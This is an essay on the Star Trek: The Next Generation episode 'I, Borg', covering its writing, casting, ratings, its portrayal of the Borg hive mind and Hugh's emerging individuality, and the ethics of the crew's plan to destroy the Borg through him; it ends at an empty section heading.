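# The Star Trek episode "I, Borg" and its individuated drone, Hugh

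## The episode, its story and how it was made

"I, Borg" is the twenty-third episode of the fifth season of the American science fiction series *Star Trek: The Next Generation*. René Echevarria wrote it, Robert Lederman directed it, and it first aired in the United States in May 1992. The series follows the crew of the starship *Enterprise* in the twenty-fourth century. They serve in Starfleet, the fleet of a union of planets called the Federation. In this episode they rescue an injured member of an enemy race, plan to send him home as a weapon, and change their minds once he has a name and a will of his own.

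The enemy is the Borg, a civilisation of cyborgs, living beings with machine parts, who share a single mind called the Collective. Each Borg is called a drone and has a numbered designation instead of a name. The Borg grow by assimilation, which means both forcibly turning people into drones and taking a culture's knowledge and technology.

### The Borg before 1992

Maurice Hurley, who wrote the Borg's first appearance, "Q Who" (May 1989), originally conceived them as an insect race with a shared consciousness. Insects cost too much to put on screen, so the Borg became cyborgs but kept the shared mind. In the episode, Q, a nearly all-powerful being who thinks the *Enterprise*'s captain overconfident, throws the ship across the galaxy, where it meets a cube-shaped vessel. The Borg aboard do not answer the crew's calls. A drone appears in the engine room and starts probing the computers without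 speaking to anyone. The crew kill it, but its replacement is already immune to their weapons. The Borg then demand surrender and cut a section out of the ship, killing eighteen people. The captain tries peace, force and flight in turn, and the crew survive only because he finally begs Q to take them home.

In that first story the Borg seemed to want machinery. In "The Best of Both Worlds", a two-part story from June and September 1990, they come for a person, Captain Jean-Luc Picard. Memory Alpha, a fan-written Star Trek encyclopedia, reproduces their exchange after they seize him. Picard protests that his culture is based on freedom and self-determination. The Borg reply that both are irrelevant, and when he says that humans would rather die, they tell him that death is irrelevant too. Picard has nothing to threaten or offer them, because the Borg don't value the things humans bargain over.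 They want a human voice to speak for them during the conquest of Earth, so they surgically turn him into a drone called Locutus.

The Borg first use Picard's knowledge against his own crew. The crew's one real hope is a weapon converted from part of their ship, but it does no damage to the Borg vessel when they fire it. As Memory Alpha recounts the scene, Locutus, the assimilated Picard, explains that Picard's knowledge and experience now belong to the Collective, which has prepared for anything the Federation might try. Starfleet gathers a fleet at the star Wolf 359 (forty ships, according to the critic Keith DeCandido's *Star Trek: The Next Generation Rewatch*, 2012), and a single cube destroys it. The crew eventually recapture Picard, use his connection to the Collective to destroy the cube, and reverse his assimilation.

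That ending matters for the later episode because it established that a drone can become a person again and that one drone can serve as a way into the whole Collective.

### The story

Before the events of "I, Borg", the Borg had used Picard's mind against his own fleet. Guinan, who tends the ship's bar and is normally the most sympathetic listener aboard, has lost more. The Borg nearly wiped out her people, the El-Aurians, who have no homeworld left and live scattered across the galaxy. The other main characters have no such personal loss to set aside: Beverly Crusher, the ship's doctor; Geordi La Forge, its chief engineer; and Data, an android officer who works with La Forge.

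While surveying a region for possible colonies, the *Enterprise* follows a signal to a moon and finds a crashed Borg ship. Four drones are dead and a fifth, an adolescent, is barely alive. Worf, the security chief, advises killing him and making it look as if he died in the crash. Dr. Crusher will not abandon a patient, and Captain Picard lets her treat him aboard, in a cell whose surrounding field cuts him off from the Collective. The drone needs new implants, and Picard sees an opportunity to have them carry an invasive program, an impossible geometric figure that would make the Collective fail while analysing it. Crusher objects that this means wiping out a race.

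The drone's designation is Third of Five, but during tests he gets the name Hugh. Over the next two days he begins to ask questions and decides that La Forge is his friend. La Forge starts to doubt the plan. Guinan does too, after La Forge goads her into visiting the cell, and she presses Picard to meet Hugh before using him. Picard meets him, posing as Locutus, and orders him to help assimilate the ship, but Hugh refuses.

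Picard drops the program, and the crew decide instead to return Hugh with his memories intact, hoping that his sense of self will spread. Crusher asks what happens if he does not want to go, so Picard offers him asylum. Hugh would like to stay with La Forge, but a Borg scout ship is on its way and he knows that the Borg will keep looking for him, so he chooses to go back. The *Enterprise* hides in the outer layers of the nearby star while La Forge waits with Hugh at the crash site, since the Borg ignore individuals who pose no threat. Two drones arrive, link with Hugh and strip the dead of their components. As the three beam away, Hugh looks at La Forge one last time and nods slightly.

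### Writing the episode

After the success of "The Best of Both Worlds", the writers wanted to bring the Borg back, but this was difficult because the *Enterprise* had only just survived them the last time. Ronald D. Moore, one of the writers, said that the show kept calling the Borg unstoppable, and that "if we keep stopping them it undercuts how unstoppable they truly are". In the same remarks, which Memory Alpha quotes from a book of interviews, he also complained that a huge collective gives the other characters nobody to talk to and the audience nobody to relate to.

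DeCandido's *Star Trek* column on "I, Borg" (2012) explains why the Borg were hard to write new stories about. They adapt, so a trick that beats them once should not work again, and each new story needs another believable one. They also resemble a force of nature, whereas the recurring villains who last have personalities. In his view, the story that had caused the problem also offered a solution. Picard had gone into the Collective and come out again, so a writer could ask what would happen to another drone who lost the connection.

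The idea for the episode came out of a staff retreat in the autumn of 1991. Echevarria, then a story editor on the series, remembered it as a flash of inspiration to reverse the usual view of the Borg and stay close to a single drone. Memory Alpha quotes him as asking himself, "What would just one Borg be like – by himself?" The idea answered Moore because Hugh can hold a conversation, which the Collective cannot, and the script never requires anyone to defeat the Borg. The *Enterprise* spends the climax hiding from a scout ship. Some fans felt that the Borg lost something in the process.

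Peter David's novel *Vendetta*, published a year before the episode aired, also has La Forge dealing with a drone separated from the Collective. DeCandido points out that David's drone, unlike Echevarria's, never recovers any individuality. The episode's plot depends on Hugh becoming an individual again.

Echevarria alone received the screen credit, but the producer Jeri Taylor also polished the script. She likened Hugh to the hero of *Edward Scissorhands*, the 1990 film about a gentle artificial young man with blades for hands. The comparison suits a boy who means no harm but whose body is a weapon. Memory Alpha reports that it influenced the choice of actor and how Lederman directed him.

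Rick Berman, an executive producer, said he fell in love with the story as soon as he saw it. He singled out the arrangement of the characters, with Picard and Guinan, whom the Borg had hurt, starting out prejudiced and La Forge and Crusher starting out open-minded. Much of the episode consists of different pairs of characters in a room. Michael Piller, who had written "The Best of Both Worlds", called the episode his favourite of the season.

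The episode's title is a pun on "cyborg" and alludes to Isaac Asimov's story collection *I, Robot*, whose title borrowed its form from Robert Graves's novel *I, Claudius*. The comma appears in the script but not in the on-screen title.

### Casting and filming

Almost thirty actors auditioned for Hugh. The part went to Jonathan Del Arco, who had grown up on the original *Star Trek*. He had once auditioned to play Wesley Crusher in *The Next Generation* and was so disappointed at losing the role that he refused to watch the show. As a result, he didn't know what a Borg was. To get a sense of how the character would look and move, he fixed the cap of a shaving-foam can over one eye and put on a stiff white shirt. At the audition, he kept to himself while the other actors chatted. He recalled thinking, "They're all here to pretend to be a Borg, when I am one," in an interview with the newspaper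 *Metro* quoted in Gizmodo's *Picard's Jonathan Del Arco Shares the Heartbreaking Story That Inspired His Approach*.

Jonathan del Arco, who played Hugh, had recently lost his partner, Eddie, to AIDS. He had given up acting to care for Eddie, he told the journalist Darren Scott, and when he opened the script he heard Eddie's voice. Eddie had developed dementia before he died. In the interview with Krishna, *Picard's Jonathan del Arco discusses that hug, Hugh's journey, and inspiration*, del Arco describes Eddie in that state as "an incredibly open-hearted innocent" and says that he played Hugh the same way, though not by conscious choice.

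He was recalling this nearly thirty years later, and in 1994 he had told the story differently, speaking of a childhood friend who had died. Both times, he said that he heard a dead man's voice in the lines, full of wonder, and based Hugh on it. The later version also explains a quality in the performance that the script alone might not have produced. Hugh seems disoriented rather than robotic, and he trusts the people around him to guide him.

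Filming ran from 6 to 16 March 1992, starting three days after the final draft of the script was finished. Lederman was the show's film editor and had not directed an episode before. He and Del Arco devised a "Borg meter", a scale on which one meant fully Borg and ten meant nearly human. Every scene had a number, so Lederman could tell Del Arco in rehearsal that he was at six and needed to be at eight. The scale helped because Hugh's progress had to be gradual enough for an audience to follow within a single episode.

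The plot calls for Hugh to take out his artificial eye and hand it over, so Michael Westmore's make-up team built an eyepiece that magnets held in place. It contained a hologram, and small lights showed when he removed it. The team also replaced the club-like arm of earlier drones with a foam-rubber glove that carried attachments.

### Broadcast and audience

The episode aired in the week of 10 May 1992. Memory Alpha and DeCandido both give the date as 11 May, but the differences arise because each station chose its own time within a given week. Paramount, the studio behind *The Next Generation*, sold the series directly to local stations instead of to a network, an arrangement known as syndication.

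"I, Borg" received a Nielsen rating of 12.8. This means that an estimated 12.8% of American households with a television were watching in an average minute of the episode, according to the definition in The Christian Science Monitor's *What the numbers mean*. Deseret News' *The A.C. Nielsen Rankings* gives a total of 92.1 million television households for the 1991–92 season, so the rating comes to about 11.8 million homes. The number of people watching would have been higher, since many homes had more than one viewer.

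A figure of 12.8 would have tied with the news programme *48 Hours* for twenty-ninth place, a little behind *The Cosby Show*, in the network rankings that Deseret News printed for one week of that March. The comparison somewhat favours *Star Trek*, because about two-thirds of the stations that carried the series showed each episode twice a week, as Cerone noted in *'Star Trek' – Still on the Beam* (1992). Viewers of network programmes did not get that second chance to watch.

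*Star Trek Ratings History* (Fuller, 1999) gives an average audience of about 11.5 million homes for the 1991–92 season, the highest of the series' seven seasons. "I, Borg" drew slightly more than that and was the seventh most watched episode of the year.

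## How the episode pictures a hive mind and Hugh's emerging self

### The Collective and its parts

Most of what viewers learn about the Collective in "I, Borg" comes from Hugh's puzzlement at being without it. On a Borg ship he hears the voices of all the other drones aboard. He doesn't understand what a doctor is for, because the Borg have none and the Collective reabsorbs its sick and injured. The two drones who come to fetch him take what they want from their dead companions, and the bodies then disintegrate. Even a drone's designation describes its place in a group. "Third of Five" is one member of a set of five. Memory Alpha traces this way of naming drones to this episode.

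These habits make sense if the only mind worth preserving is the Collective's. Relke (2006), in *Drones, Clones and Alpha Babes*, describes a similar real-world proposal from 1980, in which the naturalist Eugene Ott argued that a shared mind could preserve a person's identity after the body died. If so, the Borg lose very little when a drone dies.

Picard knows from his own assimilation that a drone's brain comes to depend on its implants, and he warns Crusher that removing Hugh's permanently would kill him. But Hugh can live without the link to the Collective, and the story depends on this. With working implants and a power conduit to feed from, he survives in a cell that blocks all the Collective's signals. According to *The Borg as Contagious Collectivist Techno‐Totalitarian Transhumanists* (2016), the link also rests on the assumption that thoughts, memories and personality are patterns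 of neural energy that a machine can transmit and alter.

Hugh is a cyborg, not an artificial intelligence. He has a living body and brain, and Q introduces the Borg in "Q Who" as "enhanced humanoid". Yet the crew often talk about him as if he were a device. Picard asks whether new implants would give La Forge access to the drone's root commands, and La Forge uses perception tests to work out where they could insert a program. Hugh makes the mistake easier when he calmly removes his artificial eye and hands it over. But Crusher insists that she sees "a living, breathing boy".

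La Forge has a prosthesis too, a visor that lets him see. In his review *I, Borg*, posted online the week the episode aired, Lynch (1992) regretted that Hugh never remarks on it. Such a remark would have shown that having machine parts is not what separates a drone from the crew.

Relke compares the Collective with the theory of the human mind in *The Society of Mind* (1986), by the artificial intelligence researcher Marvin Minsky. Minsky proposed that a mind consists of many small processes, each doing something simple that needs no thought, and that intelligence comes from the way they join together. A single Borg, Relke writes, is likewise "mindless by itself". That fits the silent drone who probed the ship's computers in "Q Who", but it doesn't fit Hugh. One of Minsky's processes could still do only its one simple job outside a mind. Hugh solves spatial puzzles, asks what the tests are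 for and works out that a stranger is lonely, all while separated from the Collective, so the Collective isn't building a mind out of mindless parts.

It is harder to say what being part of the Collective is like. In an online discussion, *Re: Borg... sounds Swedish* (1997), the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg wrote that there might be just one big consciousness, or each drone might think for itself while remaining part of the Collective. Hugh's talk of voices slightly favours the second idea, since hearing voices requires a listener distinct from the speakers. But he describes them only after the link has broken, when he has already begun to see himself as separate.

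*In Defence of the Hivemind Society* (Danaher and Petersen, 2020) offers more precise terms. A group has rational unity to the extent that its members share beliefs, desires, intentions and deliberation. It has phenomenological unity to the extent that they share experiences, such as seeing or feeling the same thing. In the broad sense, a hive mind is any set of individuals who together form a further agent, which can include a couple or a company. In the narrow sense, the members have dissolved into the whole and cannot be recovered as separate beings. Danaher and Petersen call this narrow kind "Borg-like", but the label does not fit Hugh, who is a separate being within two days of losing contact with the Collective.

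### From Third of Five to Hugh

The drone wakes alone and searches the cell for a terminal that would connect him to the Collective. Crusher says that if she didn't know better, she would think he was scared. When La Forge and Worf bring him the power conduit, he shows no gratitude and recites the usual Borg threats. La Forge replies that the drone is hardly in a position to make demands. So far, his fear is the only sign of anything personal, and Crusher has to infer it from his behavior.

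In the laboratory, the drone asks Crusher and La Forge for their designations. Crusher explains that they have names instead, and he asks, "Do I have a name?" La Forge asks whether he wants one. Crusher starts again, introducing herself and La Forge, and gets as far as "and you". The drone repeats "you", La Forge turns it into the name Hugh, and the drone agrees, saying "We are Hugh."

As the tests go on, Hugh tells Crusher and La Forge how quiet the ship is. Crusher realises he is lonely. La Forge tells him he can go back to the Collective afterwards, which almost seems to please Hugh.

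Guinan then comes to Hugh's cell, angry, to tell him that resistance is not futile. "Resistance… is not futile?" he asks, questioning a Borg slogan for the first time. She tells him that her people resisted and that few of them are left. In Lynch's account of the scene, Hugh answers haltingly, "What you are saying is that you are lonely," and adds that he is too, which leaves Guinan with nothing to say.

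Back with La Forge, Hugh asks why the crew keep examining him. La Forge says that they want to learn about other species. Hugh points out that assimilation teaches the Borg everything about a species, so he can't see why humans object to it. La Forge explains that assimilation would take away his sense of self, and says that he would rather die than lose it. He also observes that Hugh always says "we" and never "I". When Hugh asks how La Forge copes with loneliness, La Forge says that he has friends and describes what a friend is. Hugh decides that the description fits the two of them.

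Picard stays away from Hugh until Guinan presses him to meet the drone. He then has Hugh brought to his ready room, the captain's private office, and tells Worf to wait outside. Hugh addresses Picard as Locutus. Picard takes up the role, hoping to bring out whatever remains of the drone, and orders Hugh to identify himself. Hugh gives his new name, but when Picard says that this is not a Borg designation, he reverts to his old one, Third of Five.

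Picard then turns to the assimilation of the ship. Hugh tells him that the humans do not want it and will resist. He pleads for La Forge, who would die rather than submit. Picard orders him to help anyway, and Hugh replies, in Lynch's transcription, "I will not assist you." The "I" startles Picard, who objects that Hugh is Borg. "No," Hugh says. "I am Hugh."

When Picard later offers Hugh asylum, the idea of choosing confuses him at first. Before he goes back to the Borg, Hugh tells Picard, "I do not want to forget that I am Hugh."

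### What the signs prove

The word "I" shocks Picard more than anything else, but it is the weakest evidence of a self. Hugh has already used it in "Do I have a name?", well before La Forge tells him that he never does. According to Memory Alpha, Echevarria admitted this script error with some embarrassment in an audio commentary. The crew had already filmed the scene by the time he noticed the mistake and told Jeri Taylor. A stronger objection to relying on the pronoun is that Locutus says "I am Locutus" while acting entirely for the Collective, so a drone can say "I" without having a will of its own.

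At first, Hugh's name is weak evidence that he has a self. La Forge made it up, and Hugh drops it as soon as Locutus objects. It is stronger evidence when Hugh says he doesn't want to forget it, because by then he is thinking about his own future and something he could lose.

The remark to Guinan is harder to explain away. Hugh has only just learned to apply the idea of loneliness to himself, yet he applies it to a hostile visitor who hasn't mentioned feeling lonely. Even if he is only matching facts, since she has few of her own kind around her and he has none, people often recognise loneliness this way. The remark shows that he has some idea of his own condition and can see it in somebody else.

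Hugh's refusal in the ready room shows that he will act on what he feels. As TrekToday's *Retro Review* points out, he disobeys a direct order from what he believes is the voice of the Collective. La Forge isn't there to encourage him. Hugh isn't just being stubborn either, because he gave way a moment earlier over what to call himself and stands firm only when his friend's life is at stake.

Hugh wants to stay, but he weighs this against the danger to other people and decides to go back to the Borg. Obedience can't easily explain his decision, because Picard and La Forge have told him that he may stay.

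Picard had already argued about what makes someone a person in "The Measure of a Man" (1989), three years earlier. A Starfleet roboticist wants to take Data apart for research, and at a hearing Picard defends Data's right to refuse. As Relke summarises the argument, Data is sentient because he is intelligent, self-aware and conscious. Hugh shows intelligence in the spatial test and self-awareness by the time he reaches the ready room. Nobody can observe consciousness from outside in either of them, though most people would more readily attribute it to Hugh because he has a living brain.

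DeCandido argues in his *Star Trek* column that Hugh is as much an individual as Data, so the rights that Picard claimed for Data belong to Hugh as well. Yet TrekToday notes that Picard and Guinan both begin "I, Borg" on the opposite side from the one they took over Data. Data never raises the comparison, and he helps La Forge design the invasive program. His silence is odd because he once feared something close to what Hugh fears. When the roboticist promised that his memories would survive the procedure, Data replied that "the flavour of the moment" could still be lost.

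### A new self or a recovered one

Lynch enjoyed the episode but thought Hugh changed too quickly. He would have kept Hugh aboard for at least another couple of weeks and made the story a two-parter, though he recognized that the writers would then have needed a way to hold off the other Borg. He had no complaint about Jonathan Del Arco's performance as Hugh, whose whole way of speaking changes as the story goes on.

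Christopher L. Bennett, who writes *Star Trek* novels, suggested in a comment under DeCandido's column why Hugh changes so quickly. In Bennett's view, a drone spends its entire life going along with the minds around it, so when Hugh finds himself among people who believe in individual life and free will, he goes along with them instead. He "let himself be assimilated into the Enterprise crew's culture". On this reading, Hugh becomes an individual easily because he is a typical Borg. Bennett contrasts him with Seven of Nine, a later character whom the Borg took as a child and who fights hard against becoming human again.

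Bennett's theory explains why Hugh picks up the crew's ideas so readily. It can even explain his refusal, since he sides with the group he has been living among. It works less well for Guinan's visit, because she arrives not wanting to befriend him and he tells her something about herself that she hasn't said. Even if Hugh did get his values by conforming, they could still be his own, since most children acquire their first values in much the same way.

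On Eric Molinsky's podcast *Imaginary Worlds*, Shawn Taylor, who teaches at San Francisco State, instead compared Hugh to a person coming out of a cult. Outsiders may have had their own ideas about the cult's members, he suggested, but they begin to sympathise when someone leaves, has to fit back into ordinary society, and they realise what the cult did to that person. The comparison describes the crew's change of heart well. It also implies that Hugh had an ordinary life for the Borg to take away.

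Whether Hugh had an earlier identity depends on where drones come from, which *Star Trek* has explained in two ways. In "Q Who", the Borg raise drones from infancy aboard their ships. In later stories, beginning with the film *First Contact* (1996), drones are people whom the Borg have captured and converted. The Borg had already assimilated Picard in a 1990 story, so both kinds of drone were possible when Echevarria wrote Hugh. Bennett's novel *Greater Than the Sum* includes both. In it, the Borg tend to staff their frontiers with drones they have raised themselves, on the theory that a drone with no earlier identity won't go astray if the link fails.

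If the Borg grew Hugh, his self is new, and there is no earlier person for the crew to set free. The crew are then more like parents or teachers than rescuers, and they bear some responsibility for what he comes to value. The Collective is the only home he has ever had. If the Borg assimilated him, he once had another name and perhaps a family, and the crew should try to find out who he was. DeCandido leans towards the second view when he describes the premise as "the person he or she was" beginning to return.

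The episode fits the first account better. Hugh mentions no earlier life, and he asks about having a name as if the idea were new to him. But even if the Borg did capture him, the Hugh who defies Picard was mostly formed aboard the *Enterprise*, where he got the name he insists on and met the friend he defends.

Danaher and Petersen discuss an argument by the philosopher Christine Korsgaard that suggests another reason Hugh might change so fast. Korsgaard holds that people are unified agents out of practical necessity, because a person has many competing motives but only one body, and so has to settle on a single plan of action. She was not writing about Hugh, but the idea fits him well. The Collective decides everything for a linked drone, but once Hugh is alone, he has to answer Crusher's questions himself. If Korsgaard is right, the isolation would have started to make him an individual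 even if nobody had given him a name or told him about friendship.

### Individualism and the case for hive minds

Everyone who explains life to Hugh already believes in individuality. Lederman's "Borg meter" rests on the same belief, because it counts every step away from the Collective as a step towards humanity.

In *The Totalitarianism of the Borg*, Gibson (2022) applies two models of total control from the philosopher Alan Haworth to the Borg Collective. A government can shrink the space in which people are free to act, or it can dominate their wills so that they no longer try to resist. Gibson argues that the Collective does both, because it watches its drones constantly and leaves them unable to disobey even if they had room to. Hugh's story supports this argument, because he becomes able to refuse an order only after he loses contact with the Collective.

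But Hugh also loses the company of the collective when he leaves it. TrekToday calls loneliness the down side of individuality, since individuals don't have thousands of other voices to turn to when a decision is hard or life is dull. Crusher feels sorry for him, but none of the crew wonders whether the Borg might have something worth keeping. A reader commenting under DeCandido's column suggested that the Borg would see the crew's beliefs as "a cult of individuality", which reverses Taylor's comparison.

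The Companion's *Seven of None*, an essay about Seven of Nine's removal from the Collective, tries to state the Borg's side fairly. By their own account, the Borg don't kill the people they assimilate, who live on inside the Collective and contribute their strengths to a common purpose. Starfleet officers also give up some individuality when they wear a uniform and follow orders, though they choose to do so and are free to leave. The essay argues that the Borg's goal of perfection is itself unethical, because a perfect state could never change and people need change and growth to be happy. This argument is less convincing than the point about being free to leave, because the Borg are always absorbing something new and show no sign of nearing a state in which nothing changes.

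Danaher and Petersen go further and argue that a hive mind could be good to join. They imagine a Borg-like collective that arrives on Earth but, unlike the Borg, lets each person decide whether to merge with it. Those who joined could share thoughts and feelings that even the closest couples can't fully share now, and could solve problems too large for any one mind. They might also become less selfish. On this point, Danaher and Petersen draw on the philosopher Derek Parfit, who came to believe that there is no deep fact about being a separate self. Parfit wrote that he had felt imprisoned in a glass tunnel until he changed his mind, and then its walls disappeared. Joining could also give people's lives meaning by making them part of something larger and possibly much longer-lasting than themselves.

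Hugh's homesickness lends some support to the point about intimacy, since he misses the voices badly. Danaher and Petersen consider the objection that intimacy needs two separate people. They answer that people who want intimacy are usually trying to get past the barriers between them, and that the idea of intimacy sets no point at which they should stop. Hugh's story favours the objection, because he had constant company in the Collective but has a friend only once he and La Forge are separate people.

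Another philosopher, Tim Christie, used a Borg-like society as a thought experiment and concluded that its morality would be so different from ours that we can hardly imagine it. He also argued that human morality starts from the biological fact that each of us is a separate organism. Danaher and Petersen reply that technology could change this fact gradually. People already share thoughts and experiences through devices, and they might welcome each small step towards closer connection.

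Danaher and Petersen suggest in a footnote that the Borg are villains because they don't ask for consent, at least from our present individualist point of view. They think that people who joined a hive mind and kept enough individuality should be free to withdraw. For those who would dissolve into it completely, they compare joining to voluntary euthanasia. As far as the episode shows, nobody asked Hugh whether he wanted to belong to the Collective, and the crew didn't ask before they cut him off from it. Picard eventually asks him what he wants, but only after he has come to see himself as Hugh, and he might have answered differently when he was still Third of Five.

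## The plan to destroy the Borg and the arguments over it

### How the invasive program works

The invasive program would enter the drone's brain through his new implants. In his *Star Trek* column, DeCandido explains that the Borg would detect a more ordinary program, so La Forge and Data design a geometric figure. The figure resembles M. C. Escher's endless staircase, which can be drawn but not built, and appears on a screen on the ship as "Topological Anomaly 4747".

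Hugh would receive the figure and try to analyse it. When the Borg recovered him and restored his link, the figure would pass into the Collective, which would try to analyse it too. Each attempt would give a different anomalous result, and these results would interact to produce more anomalies until the Collective had no capacity left for anything else. La Forge and Data expect total failure within a few months. TrekToday presumes that the drones would then starve.

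This could overwhelm even an enormous mind because the anomalies multiply. Suppose, using invented numbers, that analysing an anomaly takes two days and leaves two new ones in its place. One anomaly becomes 1,024 after twenty days, about a million after forty and about a trillion after eighty. If the Collective could handle a trillion at once, it would reach its limit within three months, and doubling its capacity would add only two days. A single unsolvable puzzle that never multiplied would hardly slow it down.

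DeCandido compares the plan with "I, Mudd", a 1967 episode of the original *Star Trek* in which Captain Kirk's crew disable an android with a paradox. They tell it that everything a certain man says is a lie, and the man then says that he is lying. The android alternates between two answers and breaks down. La Forge's figure is a more sophisticated version of the same trick, because the work of analysing it grows instead of repeating.

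Sean O'Hara, a reader commenting under DeCandido's column, was not persuaded. He asked why the Borg wouldn't recognise that the analysis was futile and give up, as Data evidently can, since he helps to design the figure without being harmed. The objection is a good one, because a few comparisons can show that such a figure is impossible. The Penrose triangle, for example, is a drawing of three bars in which each bar seems to run further from the viewer than the last. Anyone who follows the bars round returns to the starting point, which would have to be further away than itself, so no such object can exist. The Collective could run this kind of check on any figure with a limited number of parts, then file it as impossible. Even if it missed the contradiction, it could set a time limit and abandon the search, as ordinary software does.

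The plan works only if the Borg keep running an analysis that is failing. There is some evidence that they would. A fan-written *Star Trek* recap on the website TV Tropes points out that Hugh tells Picard that no Borg leaves the Collective, although Picard himself has left it. A mind that ignores its own defeats might also ignore a failing analysis. But the Borg are known for adapting, and the weapon would take months to work, which gives them time to adapt to it. In the closest precedent, the command that the crew sent through Locutus's link in a 1990 episode destroyed one attacking ship and left the rest of the Borg unharmed.

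### The officers' debate

The officers argue about whether to use the program and largely assume it would work. Only Crusher objects. Memory Alpha quotes her telling the others to be clear that they are "talking about annihilating an entire race". Picard agrees that this would normally be unconscionable but says the Borg leave them little choice. William Riker, the first officer, says they are at war. When Crusher replies that nobody has declared war, Deanna Troi, the ship's counsellor, answers that the Borg have, by attacking at every encounter.

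Crusher then appeals to the rules of war, which forbid killing civilians indiscriminately. According to TrekToday, Riker replies that there are no civilians among the Borg. Picard adds that "genocide" means little when the victim is essentially a single organism. Crusher loses the argument and helps with the tests under protest.

Guinan thinks even keeping the drone aboard is a mistake. While fencing with Picard, she pretends to be hurt and scores a point when he stops to ask if she is all right. "You felt sorry for me. Look what it got you," she tells him. The trick is a fair warning about enemies who fake weakness, but Hugh really is injured. She later gives La Forge a better argument, which holds even if Hugh is harmless. She says other Borg will come looking for him and will destroy the ship without any of La Forge's hesitation.

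By the time La Forge and Data present the finished program, La Forge no longer wants to use it. Picard compares him to twentieth-century scientists who grew fond of their laboratory animals, which became a problem when an experiment required killing them. He orders La Forge to "unattach" himself. TrekToday finds the comparison remarkable and would expect people of Picard's century to find such experiments abhorrent. The comparison also assumes that Hugh is not a person, which Picard needs to prove. If he is one, La Forge is attached to him because he has noticed something true about him, and Picard's detachment needs explaining.

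Guinan changes her mind after visiting the cell and goes to Picard's quarters. She calls Hugh a person, and Picard shouts that he is a Borg. She answers that if Picard means to use this person to destroy his race, he should at least "look him in the eye once" first. Picard does so, and after Hugh's refusal he asks his officers for other options. According to DeCandido, he does this because the original plan would make them no better than the Borg.

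### Self-defence and war

Killing in self-defence is usually justified only if an attack is under way or imminent and nothing milder would stop it. After "Q Who" and Wolf 359, the crew has good reason to expect another attack, and Picard learned from his capture that the Borg don't bargain. But no attack is under way when the officers first discuss the program, and the only living Borg nearby is unconscious in a cell.

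The best argument for acting anyway is that the Borg adapt. If the crew tried the program on one ship, the others might learn to resist it, so a limited attack could waste the crew's only chance. This would justify a much more drastic step than self-defence normally allows, but that step would rely on a weapon nobody has tested.

Crusher accepts infecting the Borg in some circumstances. DeCandido's *Star Trek* column on the second part of "The Best of Both Worlds" records that she and Data once proposed using nanites, microscopic robots, to infiltrate them. At the time, a Borg ship was heading for Earth and had just overwhelmed the fleet Starfleet sent to stop it. Her two positions are consistent if she objects only to destroying all the Borg when no attack is in progress.

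Riker's appeal to war removes the need for an imminent attack, since an army at war can strike first. But the rules of war then apply, so his case depends on there being no Borg civilians. Riker himself should doubt this, because in "Q Who" he took a team aboard the Borg ship and found a nursery full of Borg children, as the *Star Trek* column on that episode recounts. Those infants weren't combatants, even if they were future drones.

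Adult drones are a harder case. They fight, but the Collective makes their decisions, and some were its victims before they fought for it. Philosophers call someone who endangers others through no fault of their own an innocent threat, and many think it permissible to kill one when there is no other way to survive. But the program would also kill drones on the far side of the galaxy who were threatening nobody at the time.

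Picard's claim that the Borg are a single organism is an answer to this objection, because it makes every drone part of the attacker. The claim has some support, since Troi sensed a single collective consciousness aboard the Borg ship in "Q Who". But it fits badly with Riker's claim that the Borg have no civilians, because a single organism has no soldiers either. Picard also knows from his own experience that a drone, unlike a severed limb, can become a separate person again.

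### Whether the plan is genocide

Victor Grech's *Crime and Punishment in Star Trek* (2017) defines genocide as the deliberate and systematic destruction of all or part of an ethnic, racial, religious or national group. The United Nations' Genocide Convention of 1948 protects the same four kinds of group and requires an intent to destroy the group as such. The convention also applies in wartime, so Riker's point would be no defence.

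The Borg don't fit neatly into any of the four kinds of group that the Genocide Convention protects. They have no known religion, and they can turn members of other species into drones, so they aren't exactly a race, even though Crusher calls them one. They come closest to a nation, with their own ships, children and way of life. A lawyer for Picard could argue that they are more like a political movement, which the Convention doesn't protect, or that they are a single organism and so have no members to kill. Intent would be harder to dispute. Picard wants safety, but the program provides it only by destroying the Borg, so their destruction is part of what he intends.

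Assimilation itself looks much like genocide. An article from the Prindle Institute, an American ethics centre, says assimilation erases a person's ties to family, religion, political groups and even species. This makes stopping the Borg more urgent, but it doesn't show that the crew may kill the victims of assimilation along with everyone else in the Collective.

Kevin Decker, a philosophy teacher who co-edited a book on *Star Trek* and philosophy, discussed the plan on Molinsky's podcast. He admitted that he didn't know whether he could have stopped himself from carrying it out. He considered Hugh clearly a person but was unsure about the other Borg. He said that whether the plan counts as genocide depends on how broadly one defines the word, but he warned against defining it so narrowly that nothing could ever qualify.

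Shawn Taylor, on the same podcast, compared the choice to triage, in which medical staff decide whom to treat first when they cannot treat everyone. The decision would then depend on how much better off everyone else would be without the Borg, and Taylor noted that nobody knows how many Borg there are. The comparison captures the pressure of the decision, but it makes the plan sound gentler than it is, because untreated patients in triage die of injuries the doctors didn't cause, while the program would kill people who could otherwise have lived. Taylor also wondered what the Vulcans and the Andorians, two other peoples of the Federation, would think, which is a fair question because only a few officers were discussing the plan.

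Grech finds that *Star Trek* never accepts war as an excuse for great crimes and that those who commit them nearly always suffer for it. This is good evidence of what the writers believed, but it can't show whether sparing a dangerous enemy is wise, because the writers also decided the consequences. In "The Survivors" (1989), which Grech discusses, Picard meets an immortal being who, in grief for his wife, has killed all fifty billion members of a violently aggressive species called the Husnock. Picard tells him, "We have no law to fit your crime," but less than three years later he is planning to wipe out the Borg.

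Picard gives up the program because of Hugh. Grech writes that he does so when he realises that he would be annihilating an entire race, but Crusher has told him this at the first meeting, and he has accepted it. Grech is more helpful when he cites the genocide scholars Frank Chalk and Kurt Jonassohn, who found that people prepare the way for genocide by regarding their victims as less than human, even as animals. Picard likewise calls Hugh "it" and compares him to a laboratory animal.

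### A patient as a weapon

Even someone who thought it right to destroy the Borg could object to doing it through Hugh. He is Crusher's patient, and the plan hides the weapon in his treatment. The crew tell him the tests are to check his new implants, when La Forge is studying how his brain works so that he can insert the program. Hugh is also a prisoner, and Grech's list of war crimes, taken from the Nuremberg trials, includes the ill-treatment of prisoners of war. According to TrekToday, the episode is about individual rights so basic that no Starfleet mission could justify violating them.

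The plan would deceive Hugh and use him, without his knowledge, to kill his own people. A defender of the plan could reply that if the danger is great enough to justify killing every Borg, deceiving one of them is a small additional wrong, but that reply addresses only the deception.

Picard's remark about being no better than the Borg is unfair to the crew as a general comparison, since they never set out to conquer anyone, but it applies more exactly to the plan for Hugh. Valeo described Picard after his assimilation as painfully aware that the Borg had "weaponized" him. They had used his mind against his own side, and he was about to do the same to Hugh.

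### Why one drone should change the verdict

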